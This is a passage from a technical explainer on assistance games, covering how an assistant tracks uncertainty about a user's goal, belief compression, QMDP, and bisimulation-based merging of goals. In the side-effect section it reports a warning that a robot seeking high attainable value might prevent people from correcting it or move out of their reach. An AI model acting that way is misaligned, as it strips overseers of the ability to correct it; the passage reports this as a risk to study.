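# Which simplifications of an assistant's uncertainty about human goals preserve optimal and safe behaviour

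## What must an assistant keep track of when it is unsure of its user's goal?

An assistance problem is a decision problem in which an assistant acts for a user without knowing exactly what the user wants. For example, a kitchen robot may not know which dish the cook has in mind. The usual mathematical treatment gives the assistant a set of candidate goals, each a complete account of what the user might value, and a probability for each goal. The assistant watches what the user does, revises the probabilities, and picks actions that do well on average across the goals that remain plausible.

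This works in theory, but in practice the set of goals soon grows too large to plan with, so designers shrink it. They merge goals that look alike, replace many goals with their average, or train a neural network to keep a summary. Some of these simplifications leave the assistant's decisions just as good, while others discard a distinction that a good decision depends on. Telling them apart requires some terms, mostly from the theory of planning.

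### Planning with a known goal and with a hidden one

An assistant that knows its user's goal faces a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the average total discounted reward from following the policy from that state. An optimal policy has the highest value. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on the theory of assistance, that standard algorithms find an optimal policy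 in polynomial time.

When part of the state is hidden, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent learns about the hidden part only through observations. The agent can hold a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation. A policy could depend on the whole history of observations and actions, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. A classic result about POMDPs is that the agent can choose optimally using only its current belief, so if two histories lead to the same belief, the same action is optimal after both. This makes the belief a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the history from which one can still compute an optimal action.

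For an assistant, the hidden part is the user's goal. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, wrote the update in its simplest form:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) · π^H(a | s, θ)

Here θ is a candidate goal and b(θ) its probability. The last factor is the human policy, the probability that a user with goal θ would take action a in state s. The assistant multiplies the old probability of each goal by how likely that goal made the user's latest action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The user's behaviour affects the assistant's beliefs about the goal only through the human policy.

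### The assistance game

Fern and colleagues treated the user as part of the environment, with fixed habits that the assistant reads as evidence. Real users notice that they have a helper and change what they do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the user a second player. Their model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), now usually goes by the name assistance game. A human and a robot collect the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The game has these parts:

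- S, the states of the world, which both players see.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the goal space. The human sees the true goal θ at the start, and it stays the same throughout.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the shared reward.
- P₀, the distribution from which nature draws the first state and the goal. Both players know it.
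- γ, the discount factor.

Each player also sees the other's actions. The aim is to find a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected reward.

In an example small enough to work by hand, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents the human's goal. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, every value of θ is equally likely. The human moves first and can make two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

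To the human, the robot's three options are worth 90(1 − θ), 50 and 90θ. The middle figure does not move with θ, because 50θ + 50(1 − θ) is always 50. Suppose the robot knew θ. Making 90 staples beats making 50 of each when 90(1 − θ) > 50, which means θ < 4/9. Making 90 paperclips beats it when 90θ > 50, which means θ > 5/9. Between those two points lies a band one ninth wide where the mixed batch is best. (These thresholds are arithmetic on the paper's payoffs, not a theorem from it.)

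The robot does not know θ, though, and must infer it from the two items the human makes. What it can infer depends on the human's policy. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below one half, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly one half. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples will make 90 more.

A human with θ = 0.49 values ninety staples at 45.9 and the mixed batch at 50. By making one of each, this human teaches the robot to produce the mixed batch, giving up 0.02 of immediate reward to gain 4.1 from the robot's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the best policy for a human who anticipates the robot in this way. The human should make one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, so this action now indicates a range of values for θ instead of a single one.

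A robot's belief about the goal depends on its model of the human's policy, and if that model is wrong, the human may be unable to correct the belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analysed a robot that helps to build one of two block shapes and assumes that the human acts as if alone. The first shape has one best next move, and the second has two, including that one. If the human wants the first shape and makes the move it requires, the robot's probability for that shape can rise from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot takes the human to be. From a start of 0.3 it reaches about 0.46, short of the one half at which the robot would change course. Whenever the robot starts with a probability below one third for the true shape, it completes the wrong one, whatever move the human makes.

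### From two players to one planner

In a cooperative game between players with different information, each player may need beliefs about the other's beliefs. Solving such games is NEXP-complete in general, which in practice means using algorithms that take doubly exponential time. Assistance games avoid this difficulty because only the goal is private.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploited that fact with a device from the theory of decentralised control, a coordinator who sees the state and both players' actions but not θ. At each turn the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, which is a table with one entry per candidate goal. In a kitchen, the table might read "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The human looks up their own goal and acts on the entry. The coordinator is a single agent in a POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states, one for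 each pair (s, θ). By the 2016 theorem, in every assistance game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward as any given pair of policies for the two players. The proof in the 2021 thesis also shows that the two players can carry out any coordinator policy by each simulating the coordinator. The exponential saving over the general problem comes from leaving past histories out of the hidden state.

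The robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, the human's goal, and can discard the rest of the history. A corollary shows that in some optimal pair of policies, the robot's action depends only on these two things, and the human's action depends only on them and the true goal.

The human's optimal policy may need to depend on the robot's belief as well as on the state and the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2016 paper for an optimal human policy that depends only on the state and the goal, but the corollary also includes the belief. In a small example, there are four equally likely goals, the human has two buttons, the world never changes, and the robot earns 1 each time it guesses the goal. A human who tracks the robot's belief can halve the possibilities with the first press and identify the goal with the second. A human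 who responds only to the state and the goal must use the same rule, random or not, for both presses, because neither the state nor the goal has changed. Two such presses cannot separate four goals with certainty. The restriction is reasonable as a simplified model of how people behave, which is how Laidlaw and colleagues use it, but it is wrong as a description of the optimal policy.

The optimal pair of policies is what the two players could achieve if they agreed on everything before the human saw θ, but nobody can program the human. Hadfield-Menell therefore separates two standards. A best response is the robot policy that earns the most against one given human policy, while the joint optimum is the best pair of policies. The thesis proves that two policies can each be a best response to the other and still earn less than some other pair. Showing that a simplification preserves the robot's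 best response therefore does not show that it is harmless. Merging goals could leave the best response to the user's current policy unchanged but rule out a better pair, in which the user would have taught the robot the difference between the merged goals.

### What planning over beliefs costs

An assistant may know what to track and still lack the computing time to find the best help. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. Assistance is a special case in which the goal is the only hidden thing and never changes, but Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best help is still PSPACE-complete, even with a fixed user policy and a fully deterministic world.

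The proof by Fern and colleagues turns each clause of a logical formula into a candidate goal, lets the user set half of the variables by coin flips, and leaves the assistant to set the rest. The user's moves carry no useful information about the goal until the end, so the difficulty lies in finding one course of action that serves all the goals at once. Fern and colleagues reasonably call such cases pathological, since most users' actions reveal their goals early. The result still rules out a fast method that works for every assistance problem, unless widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong.

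The two-player game also adds computation, because at every turn the coordinator must choose a decision rule that gives the human's action for each possible goal. There are |A^H|^|Θ| such rules, and each can be paired with any of the |A^R| robot actions. With three moves per player and six candidate goals, the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options per turn.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the exponential factor. They noticed that a planning algorithm which works backwards from the end already holds the robot's intended reply to each human action. The human knows θ. So for every state and goal the algorithm can compute the human's best action directly and discard every other decision rule. Let σ be a robot plan that takes action a^R now and continues with plan v(a^H) after the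 human does a^H. Its value is

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over a^H of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · V_v(a^H)(s′, θ)

The maximum over a^H replaces the search through decision rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each planning step requires less computation by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. In their cooking game, where each candidate goal is a recipe, the standard method took about 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and it ran out of memory with four or more. The new method took 0.3 seconds with six recipes.

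Six recipes is still a small number. The saving applies only to the set of actions. The belief still keeps one number per candidate goal, and the planner must find good actions for every belief that might arise. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, writing eight years later, still describe belief-space planning as intractable at run time. Their exact method covers a special class of games in which a single exchange reveals the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for house-building in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals, too many for any computer to store the belief as a list. Earlier work had used fewer than 20. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) observes that the goals people express in conversation are open-ended and keep changing, so a designer cannot write down Θ in advance.

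*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the players can do if they learn their policies through repeated play instead of planning. In each round, the human sees a goal and acts, the robot sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward. The goal may change from round to round. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose long-run reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would earn. It also proves that no efficient learner can guarantee a larger share within a polynomial number of rounds unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of problems that few computer scientists expect to hold.

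That barrier comes from the difficulty of compression, which here means sorting many goals into a few groups and choosing one good action for each. Suppose the human has k signals that do nothing except inform the robot, and each robot action satisfies some subset of the goals. The robot sees only the signal, so it can use at most k different replies. The best plan picks the k replies that together satisfy as many goals as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard to approximate within a factor better than 1 − 1/e. The bound applies to a single exchange per round. A user with a long time to explain one unchanging goal can send many signals, a case that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave to future work.

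### Two places to compress

An abstraction is a rule that replaces the goal space or the belief with something smaller. It matters which of the two it replaces.

A designer who compresses the goal space does so before any evidence arrives. In the office-supplies game, the designer might sort every θ into "mostly staples" and "mostly paperclips", so that the robot holds only two probabilities. This saves memory and planning, but it changes how the robot interprets evidence. If the user makes one of each, the robot needs the probability that a mostly-staples user would do so. A teaching user with θ = 0.49 would make one of each and one with θ = 0.1 would not, so that probability depends on which values of θ in the class are still plausible, which the robot no longer tracks.

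To compress its belief, the assistant first applies Bayes' rule exactly to every candidate goal, then gives the planner a summary, such as the average goal or the set of goals that remain possible. This reduces the computation needed for planning but not for updating the belief, so it doesn't help with 10^400 goals. If the assistant then keeps only the summary, the next update must also rely on it, and a summary that is good enough for choosing the current action may not be good enough for updating.

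Fern and colleagues give an early example of a compressed belief. Their "coarsened posterior" keeps only the goals that are still possible and weights them by their original probabilities instead of updated ones. They proved that if the user's policy is fixed, the assistant offers help at each step, and a wrong offer does no harm, then the expected number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the initial distribution over goals. With 1,024 equally likely folders, for example, the assistant makes at most ten wrong offers on average, however long the session. But the bound compares this assistant with one that knows the goal, so it does not measure how much performance is lost to the coarsening itself.

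The loss of an abstraction is the expected reward that the assistant gives up by planning with it, which is the reward of the best policy computed without the abstraction minus the reward of the best policy computed with it. Both rewards are measured in the real game, because a policy may earn less there than the simplified model predicts. An abstraction is lossless when its loss is zero. The belief is therefore a lossless abstraction of the history, by the 2016 corollary. Whether an abstraction is lossless depends on the rewards, the available actions, the initial probabilities and the human policy, so a lossless abstraction may stop being lossless if any of these changes.

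Not counting the human's two items, the robot in the office-supplies game earns 67.8 on average if the human can tell it the exact θ. If it learns nothing, it makes 50 of each item and earns 50. These figures are again calculated from the paper's payoffs.

Suppose the designer keeps only one bit, which records whether θ is above or below one half. The robot makes 90 paperclips if θ is above one half and 90 staples if it is below, and earns 67.5. The loss is under 0.3, because only users with θ between 4/9 and 5/9 get the wrong batch. If the boundary moves to one quarter, the abstraction is still one bit, but the robot earns 61.9 and the loss is about twenty times larger. A user with θ just above one quarter now receives 90 paperclips, worth about 22.5, when 90 staples would have been worth about 67.5.

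## When is the average of the candidate goals enough?

An assistant can also simplify its belief by replacing the probabilities of the candidate goals with a single reward function, which gives each outcome its average worth across those goals. In the office-supplies game, this reduces the whole belief to one number, the mean of θ. A robot that will learn nothing more about the goal can plan as well with the average as with the whole belief, but one that could ask the user a question may need the whole belief.

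### When no more evidence will come

Suppose the human has finished acting and the robot carries on alone, without seeing the rewards it earns. Nothing the robot observes from now on depends on the goal. Any given policy π therefore leads to the same states and actions, with the same probabilities, whichever goal is the true one. Let V^π(s; θ) be the value of following π from state s when the goal is θ, and let R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · R(s, a; θ) be the mean reward function. Then

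Σ_θ b(θ) · V^π(s; θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · Σ_θ b(θ) · R(s_t, a_t; θ) ] = E[ Σ_t γ^t · R̄(s_t, a_t) ]

The left-hand side is the expected reward of π when the robot is unsure of the goal. The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary MDP with reward R̄. They are equal because expectation is linear, meaning that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Since this holds for every policy, the best policy for R̄ is also the best policy under the robot's belief about the goal, and R̄ is a lossless summary of that belief for choosing a policy. The equality would fail if the human were still acting on the goal, because the states the robot reached would then depend on θ.

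The result comes from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which studied how to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour and then act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended it to assistance games with a learning phase, in which the human and the robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot works alone. They showed that in deployment the robot should act as if the reward parameter θ were equal to its mean under the robot's belief. In their example, the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, the robot has a uniform belief over θ between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth 75 on average, rather than the mixed batch, worth 50.

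This saves a lot of computation, because the robot can discard its belief when the learning phase ends and then solve an MDP instead of a POMDP.

The deployment theorem uses the mean of θ, but its proof uses the mean reward function. The two are equivalent in the office-supplies game because the reward is linear in θ, but they can differ in other games. Suppose θ is a user's preferred room temperature, equally likely to be 18 or 24 degrees, and the user is satisfied only within one degree of it. A robot that uses the mean θ sets the room to 21 degrees, which is wrong in both cases. The mean reward function has a peak of one half at both 18 and 24 degrees, so a robot that maximises it picks one of them and is right half the time.

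Ramachandran and Amir also state their theorem more broadly than their proof allows. They measure how far a policy falls short of the best value at each state, combine the shortfalls with a mathematical norm, and claim that the mean reward function minimises the expected result for every choice of norm. The proof covers the plain sum of the shortfalls but not, for instance, the largest one. A small counterexample has two equally likely goals and two unconnected states, with a choice between actions A and B at each:

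- At the first state, A loses 1 under goal 2 and B loses 1.1 under goal 1.
- At the second state, A loses 1 under goal 1 and B loses 1.1 under goal 2.

The mean reward is highest for A at both states, and choosing A at both gives a largest shortfall of 1 under either goal. Choosing A at the first state and B at the second gives a largest shortfall of 0 under goal 1 and 1.1 under goal 2, or 0.55 on average. The mean is therefore enough for a designer who wants to maximise expected reward, but not for one who wants to minimise the expected shortfall at the worst state.

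The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a different objection, raised by Choi and Kim in 2011, that the best policy for the mean reward can be inconsistent with the behaviour of the expert the robot learned from. One reason is that the mean includes every reward function to which the belief gives weight, and some of these may fit the expert's behaviour badly.

For a robot meant to help, though, the inconsistency can be correct. Suppose an expert walks down a corridor and out of sight. At the end are two doors, one worth 10 and the other −10, and the robot assigns equal probability to each being the good one. Staying out of the corridor is worth 1. The expert is right to go in because they know which door is good, but the robot should stay out because its expected reward from either door is 0. Choi and Kim's objection therefore matters for recovering the expert's reward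 function or imitating the expert, but not for using the mean to calculate expected reward.

### When the goal comes out after the next step

Now suppose the robot takes one more action and then learns θ, whatever that action was. From the next step on it will follow the best policy for the true goal. Let V*(s; θ) be the value of that policy from state s. The value of taking action a now, if the goal is θ, is

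Q*(s, a; θ) = R(s, a; θ) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′; θ)

and the robot should choose the action with the highest average, Σ_θ b(θ) · Q*(s, a; θ). This rule is known as QMDP. It dates from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, and so from work on POMDPs in general. Its optimality here follows directly from the assumption that the goal comes out after one step.

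QMDP averages the values of actions, which differs from averaging the rewards and then planning. Suppose the robot in the office-supplies game thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If it averages the rewards first, the mean θ is 0.5 and its best option is the mixed batch, worth 50. If it will know θ before making the batch, it will make 90 of whichever item the user prefers, worth 90 × 0.9 = 81. Both figures are averages over the same two goals, but in the second the robot chooses a separate action for each goal.

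The average of the best values is never lower than the best average value. For a robot that works alone apart from messages about the goal, the true value of its position lies between the two, so learning about the goal can add at most the difference, which is 31 in this example.

QMDP is exact only if the assistant learns the goal at once. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assumption optimistic and rarely accurate in POMDPs, though it holds exactly in their class of games where one human move identifies the goal without losing reward. Many designers use QMDP anyway because it requires solving only one MDP per candidate goal.

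### Averaging over goals or betting on one

If averaging is too slow or makes the robot too timid, a designer might have it pick one likely goal and pursue that. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with QMDP. Its assistant, CLIPS, watches a person act and give an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?" It computes a plan for each candidate goal, uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to give that instruction under each plan, and updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, which is QMDP with costs in place of rewards. The alternative, called Thompson sampling, draws one goal at random in proportion to its probability and follows the best joint plan for that goal.

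The tests used 30 problems in a gridworld, where the user wants one of four gems behind locked doors. Another 25 were set in VirtualHome, a simulated household, with 6 to 12 possible tasks in each scenario. Precision is the share of the assistant's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the right choices that it made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured plan length and the user's costs relative to CLIPS with averaging.

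| | Gridworld, averaging | Gridworld, sampling | VirtualHome, averaging | VirtualHome, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Recall | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Plan length | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| User's cost | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The differences in precision and recall are modest in the gridworld, relative to standard errors of 0.03, but large in VirtualHome. One likely reason is that more uncertainty about the goal remained in VirtualHome. CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 in the gridworld but 0.63 in VirtualHome, so a sampled goal was wrong more often there.

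One gridworld problem shows how sampling can do lasting harm. The user asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. Door 2 gives the quickest route to the blue gem, the most likely goal, but cuts off the green gem, which is also likely. Door 3 leads to both. Each key works only once, so a robot that opens the wrong door may be unable to open the other. Averaging chose Door 3, while sampling led the robot 66% of the time to open Door 2.

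The difference comes from what each method compares. Let d be the extra cost of going through Door 3 if the user wants the blue gem, and L the cost of losing the green gem if the user wants that. Averaging favours Door 3 whenever

P(green) · L > P(blue) · d

A robot that has sampled the blue gem follows a plan in which L never appears. It will save one step for a blue-gem user even if a green-gem user would lose everything.

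Sampling did better in the one gridworld problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. With averaging, the assistant acted confidently on the mistake, while with sampling it sometimes picked the right goal by luck. This only weakly favours sampling, since the mistake came from the goal inference and not from averaging.

To save time, CLIPS also drops any goal with a probability below 0.02 before averaging, which brings back part of the problem with sampling. This is harmless if the dropped goal would change little, but a 1% goal with a very large L can need more weight than all the others.

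In the comparison above, the assistant stopped updating its belief after the instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran averaging with continued updates. In the gridworld, this raised recall only from 0.97 to 1.00 for full CLIPS, but from 0.40 to 0.90 for a version that ignored the instruction and learned only from the user's movements. An assistant that kept only the averaged action values could not make these updates.

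### When the goal comes out later

The case where the user will state the goal at some later time lies between learning nothing and learning everything at once. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) analyses this case as an assistance game in which the human reveals the whole reward function at a random time t and does nothing else that matters. The robot cannot affect t or learn anything before it. The paper compares the robot to a driver without a passenger, who should wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

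Let V̄*(s) = Σ_θ b(θ) · V*(s; θ) be the mean attainable value, the average across goals of what the robot could earn from s if it knew the goal. Turner and colleagues proved that the robot should maximise

E[ Σ_{i<t} γ^i · R̄(s_i) + γ^t · V̄*(s_t) ]

where rewards depend only on the state. Until time t the robot collects the mean reward. At time t it will be in some state s_t, and what matters then is how well that state serves each of the goals. The belief doesn't change while the robot waits, so it can compute R̄ and V̄* once and forget the individual probabilities until the user speaks.

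If the goal is revealed with the same probability p at every step, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with reward (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄*(s) and discount factor (1 − p)γ. As p approaches 0, the robot plans with the mean reward alone, and at p = 1 it follows QMDP.

The office-supplies robot can illustrate the trade-off, with one added option. At each step it may make its single batch or hold the wire and wait. Its belief is again split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, and γ is 0.95. Making the mixed batch now earns 50. Waiting until the user reveals θ earns 81, discounted for the delay, which comes to

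81 · γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

This exceeds 50 when p is above about 0.085. If p is 0.05, waiting is worth only 39.5. A robot that used QMDP would still wait, because it would expect the answer at the next step, and it would expect it again at every step after that. (The thresholds follow from the theorem and the 2016 payoffs. Neither paper works this example.)

Turner and colleagues tried to explain methods that discourage an agent from causing side effects. On their account, destroying something is bad because the user may turn out to want it. They tested the idea in two small gridworlds. In Options, an agent on its way to a goal square can push a crate irreversibly into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing. One agent maximised only the reward for reaching the square. The other used attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises actions that change how well the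 agent could pursue 20 randomly chosen reward functions. Each agent's score after ten steps was its reward so far plus the most it could still earn under the true reward function.

When each of 1,000 random reward functions was treated as the true one, AUP scored higher in 78% of cases in Options, with a mean advantage of 15.59. In Damage it scored higher in only 49% of cases, with a mean advantage of 1.22 and a median of −0.03. Turner and colleagues could not explain why the two environments differed. When the true reward was 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect, AUP scored higher by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. When that reward was reversed, so that the side effect was good, AUP scored lower by only 2 and 20, because it had avoided the side effect but kept the option of causing it.

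These results support the formula as a way of scoring caution, but don't test the best policy the theorem describes. AUP is an older heuristic that Turner and colleagues did not derive from their game. It penalises any change in what the agent could achieve, including improvements, whereas V̄* rewards improvements. A variant without the absolute value, which as written penalises gains and rewards losses, produced the same behaviour in both gridworlds, so the two maps are evidently too simple to show which formula is right.

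The theorem also assumes that the robot cannot influence when the user speaks. Turner and colleagues warn that a robot seeking a high attainable value might prevent people from correcting it, or move so far away that they cannot reach it.

### When the evidence depends on what the assistant does

Most assistants learn gradually, and what they learn depends on their own choices. They can ask, wait and watch, or try something and see how the user reacts. The general method for such problems is to plan over beliefs, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe for POMDPs. If the user's replies carry information but do not otherwise change the world, the value of being in state s with belief b is

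V(s, b) = max over a of [ R̄_b(s, a) + γ · Σ_o P(o | s, b, a) · V(s_o, b_o) ]

Here o is what the robot observes next, and s_o and b_o are the resulting state and belief. The first term depends only on the mean reward. The second depends on which beliefs the robot might move to and how likely each is, and the mean does not determine that.

Compare a robot that is certain θ is 0.5 with one whose belief is split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Both have a mean of 0.5, and for both the best immediate action is the mixed batch, worth 50. Now let each ask a question that reveals θ before it makes the batch. The value of information is the gain in expected reward from the answer:

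Σ_θ b(θ) · max_a R(a; θ) − max_a Σ_θ b(θ) · R(a; θ)

This is 50 − 50 = 0 for the certain robot and 81 − 50 = 31 for the robot with the split belief. If asking the question subtracts 5 from this gain, only the robot with the split belief should ask. In the off-switch game, the same quantity gives a robot a reason to let a human decide whether to shut it down, because the human's choice is evidence about the goal.

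An answer has value only if it could change what the robot does. Suppose the user's answer to "Is it 0.1 or 0.9?" is right with probability q. Acting on the answer earns 9 + 72q on average. At q = 0.8 that is 66.6, so the question is worth 16.6. Below about q = 0.57 the robot would make the mixed batch whatever the answer, so the question is worth nothing, even though the answer would still shift the robot's belief.

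QMDP handles this situation worse than the plain mean does. Suppose the robot with the split belief can make a batch, wait with no penalty, or ask with a penalty of 5. It can learn θ only by asking, and γ = 0.95. The best plan is to ask and then make the right batch, which is worth 0.95 × 81 − 5, or about 72. A robot that uses the mean reward makes the mixed batch and earns 50. QMDP assumes that the robot will know θ after the next step whatever it does, so it values waiting at 77 and asking at 72. The robot therefore waits, learns nothing, and keeps waiting forever, earning 0. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their assistant and suggest planning over beliefs so that it can ask clarifying questions.

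Storing the variance as well as the mean does not solve the problem in general. A belief that puts probability 0.32 on θ = 0, 0.36 on θ = 0.5 and 0.32 on θ = 1 has the same mean and variance as the even split between 0.1 and 0.9. But learning θ is worth 25.6 under this belief and 31 under the split, so at a price of 28 the robot should pay to learn θ only under the split. If the belief is always a normal distribution, however, the mean and variance describe it completely, and the robot loses nothing by storing only those.

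The mean can stay the same even after the human has taught the robot something useful. At the start of the office-supplies game, the mean is 0.5 and learning θ would be worth 17.8. If the human then follows the best teaching policy and makes one of each item, the robot learns that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, where the mixed batch is always best. Learning the exact θ is now worth nothing, but the mean is still 0.5. A robot that kept only the mean could not distinguish these two situations, so it could not decide whether to ask the human about θ.

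## When can two candidate goals be merged at no cost?

An assistant that may still learn about its user's goal needs more than the average reward, but it may not need a separate probability for every goal. If two goals give the same reward for everything the assistant could do and lead the user to behave the same way, the assistant can add their probabilities and plan as if they were one goal. Identical rewards are neither necessary nor sufficient for merging two goals.

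The table below lists five equally likely goals. The user sends one or more signals, each x or y, and the robot then takes action A or B. Given the goal, the signals are independent of each other, and they do not affect the world.

| Goal | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance that a signal is x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

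Goals 1 and 2 are duplicates. Goal 5 has the same rewards as they do, but a user with goal 5 signals differently. Goals 3 and 4 have different rewards from goal 5, but users with any of these three goals signal in the same way. The robot can reduce its five probabilities to two without losing any reward, but one natural way of reducing them to three makes it lose about 6% of its reward once the user has sent four signals.

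In all but the last part of this section, the user follows a fixed policy that the robot knows. Merging two goals at "no cost" therefore means that the robot's best response to that policy is no worse after the merge.

### From equivalent states to equivalent goals

Planning theory has a standard test for whether two states of an MDP are interchangeable. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credit it to Givan, Dean and Greig, who published it in 2003. Suppose someone has sorted the states into classes. The sorting is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class meet two conditions for every action a:

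- R(s, a) = R(t, a), so both states give the same reward.
- Σ_{s′∈c} T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_{s′∈c} T(s′ | t, a) for every class c, so both states lead to each class with the same probability.

Two states are bisimilar if some sorting of this kind puts them in the same class. They can lead to different states, as long as those states are themselves bisimilar. Planning with the classes preserves optimality, because an exact solution of the smaller MDP yields an exact solution of the original, as Dean and Givan (1997) proved in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*.

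This test merges too much for an assistant, which does not see the goal the way an agent in an MDP sees its state. If we treat each goal in the table as a state, goals 1 and 5 are bisimilar, because they have the same rewards and the signals change nothing. Merging them would be correct for a robot that could see the goal, since it would choose A in either case. But a robot that has to work out the goal from the signals must remember that users with goal 5 seldom send x.

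Castro and colleagues extended the idea to POMDPs by comparing beliefs. Two beliefs are strongly bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same probability to each reward and to each observation, and the updated beliefs after each observation are again strongly bisimilar. Castro and colleagues proved that two beliefs are strongly bisimilar exactly when, for every fixed sequence of actions, they give the same probability to every sequence of rewards and observations.

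They also defined a weaker relation, in which the beliefs need only reach each class of later beliefs with the same overall probability, without matching observation by observation. This relation is not safe for merging goals. Imagine a user who starts each meal by fetching a bowl or a plate at random. With one goal, the user fetches a spoon after a bowl and a fork after a plate. With the other goal, the user does the reverse. The rewards are the same for both goals. Neither action alone is evidence about which goal the user has, but the two together identify it. The two goals are equivalent under the weaker relation. A robot that merged them would expect a spoon after a bowl half the time, however many meals it had watched, and would therefore misjudge the evidence for any third goal.

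To apply strong bisimulation to goals, compare a robot that is certain of θ with one that is certain of θ′, both in world state s. The robot observes the user's action and the next state. Let r(s, a^R; θ) be the expected reward for robot action a^R, averaged over what a user with goal θ might do in s. Castro and colleagues compare whole distributions of rewards, but the average is enough for a robot that maximises expected reward. The two goals can then share a class exactly if, in every state the robot might reach,

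r(s, a^R; θ) = r(s, a^R; θ′) for every robot action a^R

π^H(a^H | s, θ) = π^H(a^H | s, θ′) for every human action a^H

To be merged without loss, two goals must give the same rewards and the same human policy. This condition doesn't include the transition probabilities T because they don't depend on the goal.

The definition comes from POMDPs in general, but we can check directly that such a merger is lossless in an assistance game with a fixed human policy. After every human action, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of θ and θ′ by the same factor. Their sum is multiplied by that factor too, so the robot can update the sum without knowing how it divides between the two goals. The expected reward of any action also depends on the two probabilities only through their sum. Every robot policy therefore has the same value whether the robot tracks the goals together or separately.

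In the table, this leaves four classes: goals 1 and 2 together, and goals 3, 4 and 5 each alone.

### Finding the classes by splitting

With five goals in one state, a designer can find the classes by eye. In a larger problem, two goals may look the same in most states and differ in a few, and the designer needs a procedure. The usual one is partition refinement, which starts with a few large blocks and splits them until every remaining block is safe to treat as one state. Dean and Givan gave a version for MDPs that starts by grouping states with equal rewards. To use it with a hidden goal, work with pairs (s, θ) and include what the robot observes:

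1. Put two pairs in the same block if they have the same world state, the same expected reward for every robot action, and the same probability of every human action.
2. Choose two blocks, C and B, together with a robot action and a human action. For each pair in C, calculate the probability that the human takes that action and the next pair lies in B.
3. If these probabilities differ within C, split C into smaller blocks within which they are equal.
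4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no choice of blocks and actions produces a split.

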